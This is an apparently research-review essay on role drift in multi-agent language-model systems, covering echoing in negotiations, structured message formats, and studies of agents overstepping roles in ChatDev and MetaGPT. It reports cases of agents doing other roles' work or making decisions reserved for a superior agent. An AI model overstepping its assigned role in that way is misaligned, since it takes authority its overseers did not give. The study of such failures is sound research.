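The first echo came at turn 7.6 on average, and conversations with echoing averaged 9.6 turns, compared with 8.7 for the others. Many echoes must therefore occur as the deal is closing. In one printed example, the customer confirms the booking as if it worked at the hotel, but the hotel has already confirmed the room at $140, so the echo comes too late to affect the price.

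In another example, the outcome even favours the customer. A dealer offers a car for $35,500 and a backup camera for $500 more. The customer replies as if it were the dealer, saying it can include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer accepts. Echoing may still lead to worse deals on average, but these examples show that an agent can leave its role without getting a worse result.

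Overall, agents completed the transaction in 93.2 per cent of runs, but many of those conversations contained echoing. A developer who tracked only completed deals would have missed the problem. On its website, Salesforce instead writes that 93 per cent of "affected" conversations still counted as successful. The study can't support that claim. The judge looked for echoing only in completed conversations, so the results don't show how often conversations with echoing failed.

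### The role field and its effect

The schema has two fields:

```python
class AgentResponse(BaseModel):
    role: str
    message: str
```

The agent first describes its identity or role in a few words and then writes its complete reply. A hotel customer might produce this:

```json
{
  "role": "customer booking a hotel room",
  "message": "$160 is over my budget. Could you do $145 with breakfast?"
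}
```

The harness sends the partner only the `message` text. The `role` field therefore can't help the partner identify the speaker, and any benefit has to come from its effect on the agent that wrote it. The field accepts any text, so a customer that described itself as "hotel agent" would still produce a valid message.

The figure of about 9 per cent comes from 24 configurations with GPT and Sonnet models. Shekkizhar and colleagues left out the Gemini models because they failed when they had to use tools and produce structured output together. The figure therefore excludes Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had the highest rates in the study, so the fair comparison is with GPT and Sonnet models that did not use the schema.

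The rates by model give a rough idea of that baseline. Without the schema, GPT-4o averaged 33 per cent over the three commercial settings, GPT-4.1 never exceeded 13 per cent and GPT-5 never exceeded 10 per cent. Sonnet 4's best and worst settings differed by about 43 points, so its average must be at least 14 per cent. The overall baseline depends on how many configurations ran on each model, but it could be near 20 per cent, in which case the role field cut echoing by about half. If most configurations ran on GPT-5, the field may have had very little effect.

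The judge adds to the uncertainty. Its labels differed from the human reviewers' on roughly 9 per cent of their sample, and it found echoing in about the same share of the conversations that used the schema. Some of those cases could be false alarms, and the judge could have missed others. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe its input only as the complete conversation history. If that included the role fields, the word "customer" may have made an ambiguous message look more like a customer's.

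### Why stating the role might help

Because the role field comes first, what the agent writes there can influence its message. If $h$ is everything in the agent's input, $r$ the role it states and $m$ its message, then

$$P(r, m \mid h) = P(r \mid h)\,P(m \mid h, r)$$

Without the schema, the newest text before an agent's reply is usually its partner's message or a tool's output, whereas with the schema it is the agent's own role. This may be enough to make the next sentence sound more like a customer's, especially after several turns, when the system prompt is further back.

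The stated role may also stay in the agent's history. A customer agent writing its ninth message would then see eight earlier ones in which it said it was a customer. Shekkizhar and colleagues do not say whether the harness kept the role field in each agent's history or only the message text, so their result can't separate this effect from the first.

A later experiment suggests that a reminder can reduce drift without remaining in the conversation history. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. They inserted reminders at several points and removed each one from the student's context after a single reply. Four judge models rated the students' behaviour. Compared with no reminder, repeating the entire role description reduced drift by 35 to 38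 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder to follow it reduced drift by 22 to 27 per cent.

A third kind of reminder worked much better, reducing drift by 87 per cent. A separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote an instruction to correct the difference. Just naming the role may therefore be a rather weak correction, but an agent with a role field gets its reminder on every turn, while Leins and colleagues gave theirs at most five times per conversation. These figures measure how faithfully a model plays a character, which is closer to role-keeping than to task success, but they do not count echoing.

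*ContextEcho* (2026) examined a related kind of drift, in which coding agents' manner changed during very long sessions. It reports that inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens moved all 23 models tested back towards their usual assistant style. It is encouraging that such a short reminder can work after a long history. However, an agent playing a hotel customer shouldn't return to an assistant's style, so the content of the reminder has to fit the role.

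The position of a reminder also matters. Before settling on the schema, Shekkizhar and colleagues tried to refresh an agent's identity every few turns by adding it to the end of the agent's latest message in the history. But agents began to copy the added heading and identity statement into their replies, and often became more confused about their role. Unlike the role field, the added text came after the message, so it could not affect that message's wording.

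The format itself might also have helped, since writing in JSON may make a model less likely to use the chatty phrases of a customer-service assistant, whatever the first field contains. Shekkizhar and colleagues can't rule this out because they did not test a schema without a role field. The simplest control would be a schema with only a `message` field, and another would put an unrelated field, such as the date, before the message. If echoing fell just as far with either, the stated role would not be the cause.

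If the harness fills in the speaker's name after the model has finished, the label is reliable but comes too late to influence the message. Constrained decoding could make the label a reminder as well, by allowing only one value in the role field, such as "customer", and requiring the agent to fill in that field before it writes anything else.

### The right role above the wrong text

A forced label would make the role field correct every time, but it would not guarantee that the message fits. The overall rate of echoing is the sum of two cases:

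$$P(\text{echo}) = P(\text{echo and correct role}) + P(\text{echo and wrong role})$$

The 9 per cent combines the two cases, which Shekkizhar and colleagues did not count separately. A check of the role field would miss the first case, in which an agent states the right role but echoes anyway. If agents nearly always stated the right role, almost all the remaining echoing was of this kind. If agents that echoed usually also stated the wrong role, a simple program could have caught most of it by comparing the field with the assigned role. The two cases should be easy to count from the transcripts, and few other numbers would be as useful for judging whether a schema hides drift.

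An agent can state its role correctly and still speak as its partner, as the failed identity refresh shows. In it, a customer agent tells its partner that the reservation is confirmed and asks whether it can help with anything else, as hotel staff would. It then writes, in the same message, that it is a customer agent. One example doesn't show how common this is, and the agent stated its role only after speaking as hotel staff.

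Members of the same Salesforce group found a similar gap in bargaining. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time and warranty. In some conversations, each agent had to fill in a template before every offer, naming one thing to concede and one to demand in return. The individual turns then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. This result concerns task success, and the agents were stating a plan for a trade, not a role. It is still a reason to examine what agents do after they make a required statement rather than take the statement as proof.

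### Relabelling the history instead

None of these later studies repeated the role-field experiment. The closest follow-up, *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), changed the labels that agents read but kept the format of their messages. It simulated conversations between a client who wants help and a responder, using the same definition of echoing. In the baseline, both agents read one shared transcript with fixed role labels, which could lead the client's model to treat its partner's messages as its own. The new method stores who said what and gives each agent a version that labels its own messages "self" and the other agent's "partner".

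Luo and Laban tested nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. The table shows the share of conversations with echoing when both agents ran on the same model, according to a judge model and to human annotators:

| Both agents' model | Shared labels: judge | Shared labels: humans | Self and partner: judge | Self and partner: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 82% | 7.2% | 0% |
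| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32% | 41% | 22% | 0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 16% | 19% | 7.2% | 0% |

Across all nine pairings, the echoing rates found by human annotators fell from between 9 and 82 per cent to zero. The paper says in one place that annotators read every relabelled conversation, and in another that they checked only those the judge had flagged. If they checked only the flagged conversations, they could have missed some cases. Such a large drop is still good evidence that mislabelled history causes echoing, and it supports the earlier advice against presenting another agent's work as the assistant's own.

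This probably does not explain the echoing in the Salesforce study. The code for the identity refresh looks for an agent's own latest message under the "assistant" label, so the agents seem to have had correctly labelled histories already, and some still echoed in most of their conversations. Luo and Laban suggest two other causes that would apply in both studies. Training may favour behaving like a helpful assistant, and a feedback loop may form in which each agent picks up the other's small departures from its role.

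Their results also cast doubt on low echoing rates reported by a judge. After the relabelling, the judge still found echoing in 3 to 24 per cent of conversations, depending on the pairing, while the human annotators found none. Salesforce used a different judge, but some of the 9 per cent that remained with the role field could also be false positives. Human annotators would have to read those conversations to check.

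### Would it work in a software team?

The result could be different for programmers and reviewers than for buyers and sellers. The Salesforce agents had private information and partly opposed aims, while members of a software team share a goal and often much of their conversation history. Playing a customer also goes against a model's training in a way that reviewing code does not. Most models in the study echoed least in the supply setting, where both agents represented companies. Echoing may therefore be rarer in a software team, in which case a role field would have less of it to correct.

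Agents on software teams can also overstep their roles, which this experiment did not measure and a judge looking for echoing may miss. Stating the role might remind a reviewer to leave the code alone, but only if the model associates the word "reviewer" with that limit. A natural next test would be to also require a field where the agent states what it must not do.

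## Experiments comparing structured and free-text messages

The role-field experiment is unusual because it counted role drift. Most experiments that vary message format or team procedure count solved tasks or delivered messages instead, so they can't show whether structure keeps agents in their roles. They do show structure's drawbacks and other effects, which a designer would want to know before adopting it to prevent role drift.

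### Locked boxes in a network

*CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) compares typed and free-text messages on a task that needs very little reasoning. Each agent has a scrambled text and a tool that unscrambles one other agent's text. An agent knows which agent can unscramble its text but can write only to its direct neighbours in the network. It asks a neighbour to pass the text along until it reaches the right agent, which unscrambles it and sends the result back the same way. All 25 agents do this at once, so each also has to forward and unscramble texts for the others.

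Because the network never changes, the smallest possible number of messages follows from the distances. If agent $i$ is $d_i$ steps from the agent with its key, the request takes at least $d_i$ messages and the reply another $d_i$:

$$\text{minimum} = \sum_{i=1}^{25} 2d_i$$

The benchmark places the keys as far from their owners as possible. In a ring of 25 agents that distance is 12 steps, which gives $25 \times 2 \times 12 = 600$ messages. The minimum is 624 for a chain and 96 for a star, where everything passes through one central agent. It is 100 for a bipartite network, where the agents form two groups and write only to members of the other group. (The paper calls these "LLM calls", although it counts sent messages.)

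In the typed condition, an agent fills in fields for the kind of message, the scrambled text, its owner and, when forwarding, the agent that has the key. In the free-text condition, it has to write all of this in its own words as a single string. The success rate is the share of agents that recover their own text.

Averaged over the four networks, free text raised success for seven of the eleven open-weight models and lowered it for four. Two of those four were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which nearly always failed in both conditions because they could not send several messages in one turn. Two of the stronger models went in opposite directions:

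| Network | Qwen3.8-27B, typed | Qwen3.8-27B, free text | Gemma4-31B, typed | Gemma4-31B, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 55% | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| Star | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Bipartite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Ring | 75% | 93% | 89% | 77% |

Each figure is an average of only three runs. Qwen3.8-27B's improvement on the chain is far larger than the variation between runs, so free text almost certainly helped it there. The evidence that free text hurt Gemma4-31B is weaker because its bipartite results had a standard deviation of 30 points, so one bad run could explain the drop. A model's family does not predict whether free text helps or hurts, since Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size as Qwen3.8-27B, did slightly worse with free text.

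The conditions also differ in more than message format. The system prompt for typed messages has to explain five message types, the fields each one needs, and rules such as never naming a text's owner as its destination. A model may do badly with typed messages because it loses track of these instructions, and a simpler schema might fix that.

The effect of message format on the number of messages was just as inconsistent. On the chain, GLM-5.2 sent 1,248 typed messages on average, twice the minimum of 624, and 45 per cent of them were duplicates. With free text it sent 573. Qwen3.6-27B showed the opposite pattern, with 549 typed messages and 1,156 free-text ones. A request that gets lost halfway uses fewer messages than one that succeeds, so a total below 624 doesn't mean that a team was efficient.

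These results concern only routing success. Every agent in the network has the same duties, so none could take over another's role. The typed messages let ordinary software classify each message as misrouted, dropped or duplicated without a judge model, and this advantage could carry over to roles. This somewhat supports the idea that structure makes failures easier to detect, even where it doesn't make them rarer.

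### Larger gains from a lower start

*MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) compared three levels of message structure. Free-form messages had no required parts. Semi-structured messages had slots, such as evidence, confidence and next step, which agents filled in with ordinary sentences. Structured messages used a JSON-like format that also restricted the values agents could enter. The experiment tested four ways of organising the team and measured task success on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

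Bai and Shi were mainly interested in prompt optimisation, in which software tries out new wordings of the agents' system prompts and keeps those that raise the score. They adapted two existing optimisers to teams and called them MAS-GEPA and MAS-MIPRO. The table gives average scores out of 100:

| | Free-form | Semi-structured | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 21.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
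| Gain with MAS-GEPA | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Final score with MAS-GEPA | 22.8 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| Gain with MAS-MIPRO | 0.1 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Final score with MAS-MIPRO | 21.3 | 23.4 | 24.1 |

With both optimisers, the gain rises with the amount of structure, and Bai and Shi conclude that explicit shared structure leaves optimisation more room to help. But it is easy to misread this as a finding that structured teams perform better. The final score is the starting score $b$ plus the gain $g$, so structured messages finish ahead of free-form ones only if

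$$g_{\text{structured}} - g_{\text{free}} > b_{\text{free}} - b_{\text{structured}}$$

Before prompt optimisation, free-form messages led structured ones by 3.2 points. With MAS-GEPA, structured messages gained 2.7 points more than free-form ones, so the free-form teams still had the best final score. With MAS-MIPRO, structured messages gained 6.2 points more and finished ahead. The scores before optimisation, where free-form messages did best, are the relevant ones for a designer who writes the prompts by hand and never optimises them.

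The MAS-MIPRO result also depends heavily on one combination of team structure and task. In teams where all agents could write to each other, MAS-MIPRO raised the HotpotQA score with structured messages from 28 to 48. Excluding that combination for all three formats gives semi-structured messages the highest final average at 21.4, followed by structured messages at 20.7 and free-form messages at 19.6.

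Even the starting scores are hard to interpret. In one of the four arrangements, the agents work without exchanging messages and a majority vote decides the answer, so the format can't affect communication. Yet before optimisation, this arrangement scored 28 on HotpotQA with free-form output, 20 with semi-structured output and 22 with structured output. Either writing in a format made each agent's own answer worse, or the scores vary a good deal by chance. There are signs of chance variation, since MAS-GEPA raised the free-form version's HotpotQA score by 8 points but lowered the same arrangement's score by 1 point in another experiment in the paper, although team size or format may have differed.

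### What it costs to write in a format

Requiring structured messages may cause failures when a model doesn't produce the right format. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined such failures in AgentVerse, a framework in which a model first recruits the team. The model has to list a set number of agents in a set format, and if it gets this wrong, the system may never reach an answer. With Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors caused about 22 per cent of failures on a set of graduate-level science questions, 53 per cent on a broad knowledge test and 57 per cent on mathematics problems. Nearly all the other failures were wrong answers.

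These figures are shares of failures in one framework with one fairly small model. Huang and colleagues chose the case because its results were unusually poor, so the figures are weak evidence of how common format errors are in general. Constrained decoding would have prevented a badly formed list, though it could not have ensured that the recruited agents suited the task.

Format can distort the measurement of task success too. On the mathematics problems, AgentVerse with Llama-3.3-70B scored 79.0 per cent when a language model extracted and checked the answers, but 25.6 per cent under one set of fixed text-matching rules. The language-model method agreed with human judgements more than 98 per cent of the time, and the best rule-based method only 65 per cent. An experiment that compares message formats with a strict scoring program may therefore record differences in layout as differences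 in ability.

There has also been a longer dispute about whether requiring a format makes a model reason worse even when it follows the format correctly. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models became less accurate when they had to give structured output. The company .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software, objected that the prompts had put structured output at a disadvantage.

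In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when asked to answer in a format such as JSON, and how much more they lose when constrained decoding enforces that format. They tested each model with the same prompt, first without constrained decoding and then with it. Across six open-weight models and three reasoning tests, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Giving the models examples or a fuller description of the format did not remove most of the loss.

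Of the four closed models tested, only GPT-5-nano, the oldest, lost accuracy on average when merely asked for a structured format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained about a point. Enforcing the format could still lower scores in particular cases. For example, GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML but rose slightly when it enforced JSON.

Two later papers make the 2024 positions look more compatible. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that constrained decoding beats unconstrained decoding when both use the same prompt and target the same format, but also that models can reason less well in JSON than in free text. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the loss to timing, because models have to start writing valid fields before they have finished working out the answer. Performance recovered whenever models could reason freely before filling in the fields,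 and models with spare capacity lost nothing. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer in plain text and convert the answer in a second call.

The findings still differ on a few points, such as whether enforcement itself helps or slightly hurts, which may depend on the models and the decoding software. The practical advice is consistent, though, at least for task success. These studies measured the accuracy of answers, and Lee and colleagues also measured the quality of writing, which fell when models had to write in LaTeX, a typesetting format. All of the studies tested models working alone, without job roles.

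For a reviewer agent, the advice means letting it reason in free text before it fills in `verdict` and `comment`. If the harness forwards that reasoning to the programmer, the programmer again receives text that hasn't been checked against a schema, which may include a rewritten function. The harness can avoid this by forwarding only the completed fields, although the reviewer can still copy the function from its reasoning into the comment.

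### Valid calls that achieve nothing

A small pilot study shows that a schema can make an agent's actions well-formed without making them useful. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, gave an agent tools for finding software faults, such as searching logs, reading files and running tests. In one condition, the agent read prose descriptions of the tools. In another, it read JSON schemas, which the researchers generated from the same rules so that neither version contained more information. A third condition used the same schemas and also returned a detailed error message for each invalid call.

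| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the tool's rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that did not advance the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schemas cut invalid calls by about a third, but valid but useless calls more than tripled. Together, the two kinds came to 6.32 wasted calls per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas. The schemas didn't necessarily make the agent's choices worse, because Sigdel and Baral assessed usefulness only for valid calls. With prose, many useless calls probably also failed the format check and were counted only as invalid.

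The agent ran on a model with only half a billion parameters and solved no task in any condition, so the pilot can't show whether schemas help a capable agent. The pilot also tested tool calls rather than messages between agents, and it didn't measure teamwork or whether agents kept to their roles. It is mainly useful as a warning about measurement. If a team of agents switched to a message schema and a checker counted only malformed messages, the numbers could improve in the same way even if the reviewer agent kept writing code in valid messages.

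### When a short report leaves out too much

The safest schema against drift leaves hardly any room for text, such as a tester's report that allows only "pass" or "fail". Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show how a team can lose necessary information this way. In their example, one agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If each agent reports only the probability that the order was correct, both must say 50 per cent, whatever they have seen. Both reports are accurate, but the team still can't tell whether the order was correct. If the agents report the connector types instead, the team can tell with certainty.

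Chu and Shen measure this loss as the uncertainty that remains after everyone has given an exact probability, minus the uncertainty that would remain if everyone had shared all their evidence. Leaving aside information that all the agents have from the start,

$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid P) - H(Y \mid U)$$

$Y$ is the outcome, $P$ the reported probabilities, $U$ the agents' private evidence and $H$ the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For the connectors, the loss is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit, which is all the available information about the outcome.

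In other cases, agents can share just their probabilities, without the readings behind them. Suppose two sensors on a machine are each right 70 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and the prior probability of a fault is 50 per cent. If both indicate a fault, the odds of a fault are $(7/3)^2 \approx 5.4$ to 1, or about 84 per cent. Anyone who receives the two estimates of 70 per cent can calculate this without seeing the readings. In a test of this kind with three sensors, combining the agents' reports gave exactly the right probability for all 32 patterns of readings with both Qwen models tested.

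A fuller version of the connector task had 60 cases and added capacity and temperature limits. Combining the agents' probability reports gave the right answer in 44 cases, while passing the agents' facts to a final model gave the right answer in all 60. These figures measure how accurately the team predicts an outcome, not whether its agents keep to their roles.

The successful messages were numbered facts with their values, such as "E017=1", rather than free text, and a schema could easily require them. So the experiment supports choosing the right fields, and doesn't show that agents need to write whole sentences. In a software team, one agent might have read a specification that requires `None` for an empty list, while another has read code that returns 0. A schema with only a `verdict` field would hide the mismatch, but adding a field for the value returned on an empty list would reveal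 it without leaving space for a rewritten function. But the designer has to know in advance that empty lists will matter, and a free-text comment is the usual way to handle what nobody foresaw.

The order of turns can matter as much as the fields. In another task, one agent had a manual with up to 64 entries and another knew which entry the team needed. With only 64 tokens for messages, the team answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent could request the entry first, but only 74 when the first agent had to choose what to send without knowing which entry was needed. A rigid SOP in which documents only move forward would rule out such a request, whereas ChatDev's deliberate role reversal lets the assistant make one. In the cases tested, compressing the manual into a compact code also solved the problem without a request.

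However, complete information did not always lead to a correct answer. A whole manual of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens in the compact code, but the receiving model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen gave it more room to reason. A very dense message may therefore save tokens in transit but use them up again when the receiver interprets it.

### Changing the procedure instead

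Other experiments keep the message format fixed and change who does what, and when. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) ran an unusually well-controlled comparison of this kind in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and basic prompt, and only the procedure varied. They estimated probabilities for 100 events from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

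| Procedure | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of research, analysis and forecast | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent forecasts, then an average | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| A planner directing specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate with mutual criticism | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Repeated rounds until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The fixed sequence, the procedure closest to an SOP, produced the most accurate forecasts, and forced agreement produced the least accurate. But no two procedures differed by a statistically significant amount in the standard paired tests, and the fixed sequence used more than three times as many tokens as the independent forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that they would need about 500 questions to confirm that forced agreement is worse and more than 1,000 to separate most of the others. The market's prices scored 0.152, slightly better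 than any of the teams. The study measures forecasting accuracy, and the small differences give no strong reason to prefer an SOP even for that.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects from changing responsibilities. In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide how much of each goal to sacrifice. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all on the same Claude model. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

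With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the team scored about 59 percentage points below the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with the two weaker models. A shared group chat helped somewhat with some models. Programmers could not finish a subtask without approval, but reviews did not reliably help, whether they came from other programmers, separate reviewers or the manager. Telling the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system made little difference.

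Two other measures worked better. In one, the manager named a programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. Each was uneven across models when used alone, and only the combination reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level. The table gives the average improvement over the ordinary team across all five models:

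| Change | Improvement in cases caught, in points | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Specification and lead | 31.8 | 62% |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |

The group chat's improvement was not statistically significant. For the last column, the researchers had another model read the traces and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each improvement disappeared when they compared only runs in which the agents behaved similarly. A safety lead seems to work mostly because somebody then checks the whole system. The specification hardly changed how often agents checked the whole system, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it made them more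 cautious in their own parts of the program.

The model that labelled the traces had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased it towards finding carelessness in the bad runs, although it had to support every label with a quotation. The explanation was also weaker in a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The gap between team and single agent ranged from 3 to 17 points, and combining a lead with a specification was again the most reliable remedy. However, testing and fixing consistently accounted for the gap with only one model.

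These experiments measured safety outcomes and did not count role drift. The results still complicate the assumption that agents should always keep strictly to their roles, because the programmers in the unsafe teams often failed by doing so. They finished their own modules, and when they saw that the whole program would miss sick patients, they tended to treat this as somebody else's problem. Telling all eight programmers to fix any safety problem they saw, wherever it came from, did not reliably help. Giving one of them, the safety lead, the explicit job of crossing role boundaries did help. A count of how often agents changed each other's files would probably have made the ordinary team look better than the team with a safety lead.

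## How often agents take over each other's work in ChatDev and MetaGPT

The programmers in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams often failed because they kept too strictly to their own modules. Three research groups have searched traces of ordinary ChatDev and MetaGPT runs for the opposite failure, where an agent does another role's work. They found it in about 1 to 81 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the way of counting. When both frameworks ran on the same model, MetaGPT's agents overstepped less often than ChatDev's. They still overstepped despite their prescribed documents, and the documents may not explain the difference.

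### An officer who ended the discussion alone

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, aimed to catalogue every kind of failure in such systems. Human experts read more than 150 traces and drew up a list of failure types called MAST. Three of the experts then independently labelled the same five traces. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.24. They revised the definitions and repeated the test on other traces until kappa reached 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model then did the labelling, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

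One of the 14 types on the final list is disobeying a role specification, which means ignoring the duties or limits of one's role and possibly behaving like another agent. This is a little broader than overstepping. In the example, from ChatDev, a chief executive (CEO) and a chief product officer (CPO) discuss what to build before anyone writes code. The CPO ends the discussion without the CEO's agreement, making a decision that belonged to its superior.

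Cemri and colleagues also ran both frameworks on the same models, which allows a fairer comparison than most. These are the numbers of runs, out of 100, in which the labelling model found role disobedience:

| Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 45 | 12 |
| Qwen-32B | 4 | 1 |

The gap with CodeLlama-7B, a small, early coding model, is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the gap with the larger Qwen model.

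With GPT-4o, agents took over each other's work in one case in ChatDev and none in MetaGPT. With the same model, MetaGPT had well under half as many specification and coordination failures as ChatDev, but about one and a half times as many failures to check the result properly. Its advantage in specification and coordination therefore came almost entirely from having fewer failures unrelated to roles, such as repeated steps.

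Cemri and colleagues then tried to improve ChatDev by rewriting the role prompts so that only the senior agent in a pair could end a conversation. This raised the share of programming tasks solved by 9.4 percentage points. When they changed the workflow so that it ended only after the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmer had dealt with every review, the share rose by 15.6 points. These gains in task success don't show whether the agents kept to their roles any better, and the researchers consider them too small to make the system reliable.

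### A score for role clarity

Zhou and colleagues designed their role clarity score so that they could also use it in training. The similarity $s_{ij}$ between agent $i$'s messages and the description of role $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which can range from $-1$ to 1. Softmax then turns each agent's similarities into shares:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

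The temperature $\tau$ determines how strongly the shares respond to small differences in similarity. Suppose the CEO's messages have a similarity of 0.80 to the CEO's description and 0.70 to the CPO's, while the CPO's messages have 0.75 and 0.78. With $\tau = 0.05$, the shares and their distance from the ideal table are

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.88 & 0.12 \\ 0.35 & 0.65 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P - I = \begin{pmatrix} -0.12 & 0.12 \\ 0.35 & -0.35 \end{pmatrix}$$

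The distance, the Frobenius norm of $P - I$, is about 0.53, so the score is $1/(1 + 0.53) \approx 0.65$. With $\tau = 1$, the same messages would score 0.51, because the shares would all be close to one half. Scores from experiments with different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

The bottom of the scale also needs some care. If two agents' messages fit both descriptions equally well, every share is 0.5, the norm is 1 and the score is 0.5. For $n$ agents that nobody could tell apart in this way, the score is

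$$\frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{n-1}}$$

which is 0.5 for two agents but only 0.33 for five. The unmodified CEO and CPO scored 0.53 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.50 with Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 0.5 may look like half marks, but it means that the measure could hardly distinguish the two officers at all. This could be because they took over each other's work, or because two executives discussing the same product use much the same words.

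### What the fine-tuning changed

To reduce overstepping, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the CEO and the CPO on conversations that they had selected for good role-keeping. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. The training minimised the usual error in predicting the next token, plus a penalty for low role clarity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{ii}$$

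Here $p_{ii}$ is the share of agent $i$'s resemblance that goes to its own role, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. They also trained versions without the penalty. All were tested on 500 tasks from SWE-Dev, a benchmark that asks for new features in existing software:

| | Unmodified | Fine-tuned, no penalty | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, overstepping rate | 46.4% | 10.6% | 8.4% |
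| Qwen, role clarity | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Llama, overstepping rate | 43.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama, role clarity | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Nearly all of the drop in overstepping came from the selected conversations, which almost eliminated it without changing the clarity score. The penalty raised the clarity score a great deal, but it reduced Qwen's overstepping by only another 2.2 points, which is about 11 tasks and could be chance, and it didn't reduce Llama's. This is strong evidence that the clarity score and the overstepping rate measure different things.

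One likely reason is that the model in training also produces the vectors for its own messages, while the original model produces those for the role descriptions. The model in training can then reduce the penalty by changing the vectors for the CEO's messages without changing what the messages say.

### A pair of brackets

The overstepping rate may not measure overstepping as the paper defines it. Zhou and colleagues define an overstepping test case as one where an agent crosses its role's boundary at least once in ten turns, but they describe no human or model judge that checked the conversations for this. They label their results by the form of the marker that a ChatDev agent uses to close a discussion, which is the word INFO in angle brackets, followed by the decision. They also selected their training conversations by this marker, which they explain as "i.e., no overstepping".

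Their rates thus seem to depend largely on whether a discussion ended in the right format. This may well be related to whether the agents kept to their roles. If the CPO starts writing code when it should be settling what kind of product to build, the officers may never reach a decision, and the marker won't appear. But an agent could also keep to its role and leave out the brackets, and the CPO in the MAST example could pass this test by ending the discussion on its own authority.

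The paper also gives a lenient version of each rate, which accepts the word INFO with or without brackets. For unmodified Qwen, the strict rate is 46.4 per cent and the lenient rate 67.0 per cent. A more lenient test of the ending should find fewer failures, so the two figures may be swapped. Either way, about 100 of the 500 tasks change label depending on whether the brackets are required. After fine-tuning, the two versions differ by only 0.6 points, so the models learned to write the marker correctly.

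For Llama, the results of training only one officer also fit this explanation. Fine-tuning the CEO alone cut the rate from 43.4 to 0.65 per cent, although the CPO was unchanged. If the untrained CPO had often been doing the CEO's work, training the CEO probably would not have stopped it so completely. If only a correct ending counts, one agent that can write it may be enough. With Qwen, however, training the CEO alone had little effect, and training the CPO alone lowered the rate to 18.0 per cent.

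These results are therefore weak evidence about whether agents stay in their roles. They are better evidence that fine-tuning can teach agents a format, which constrained decoding could have enforced without training.

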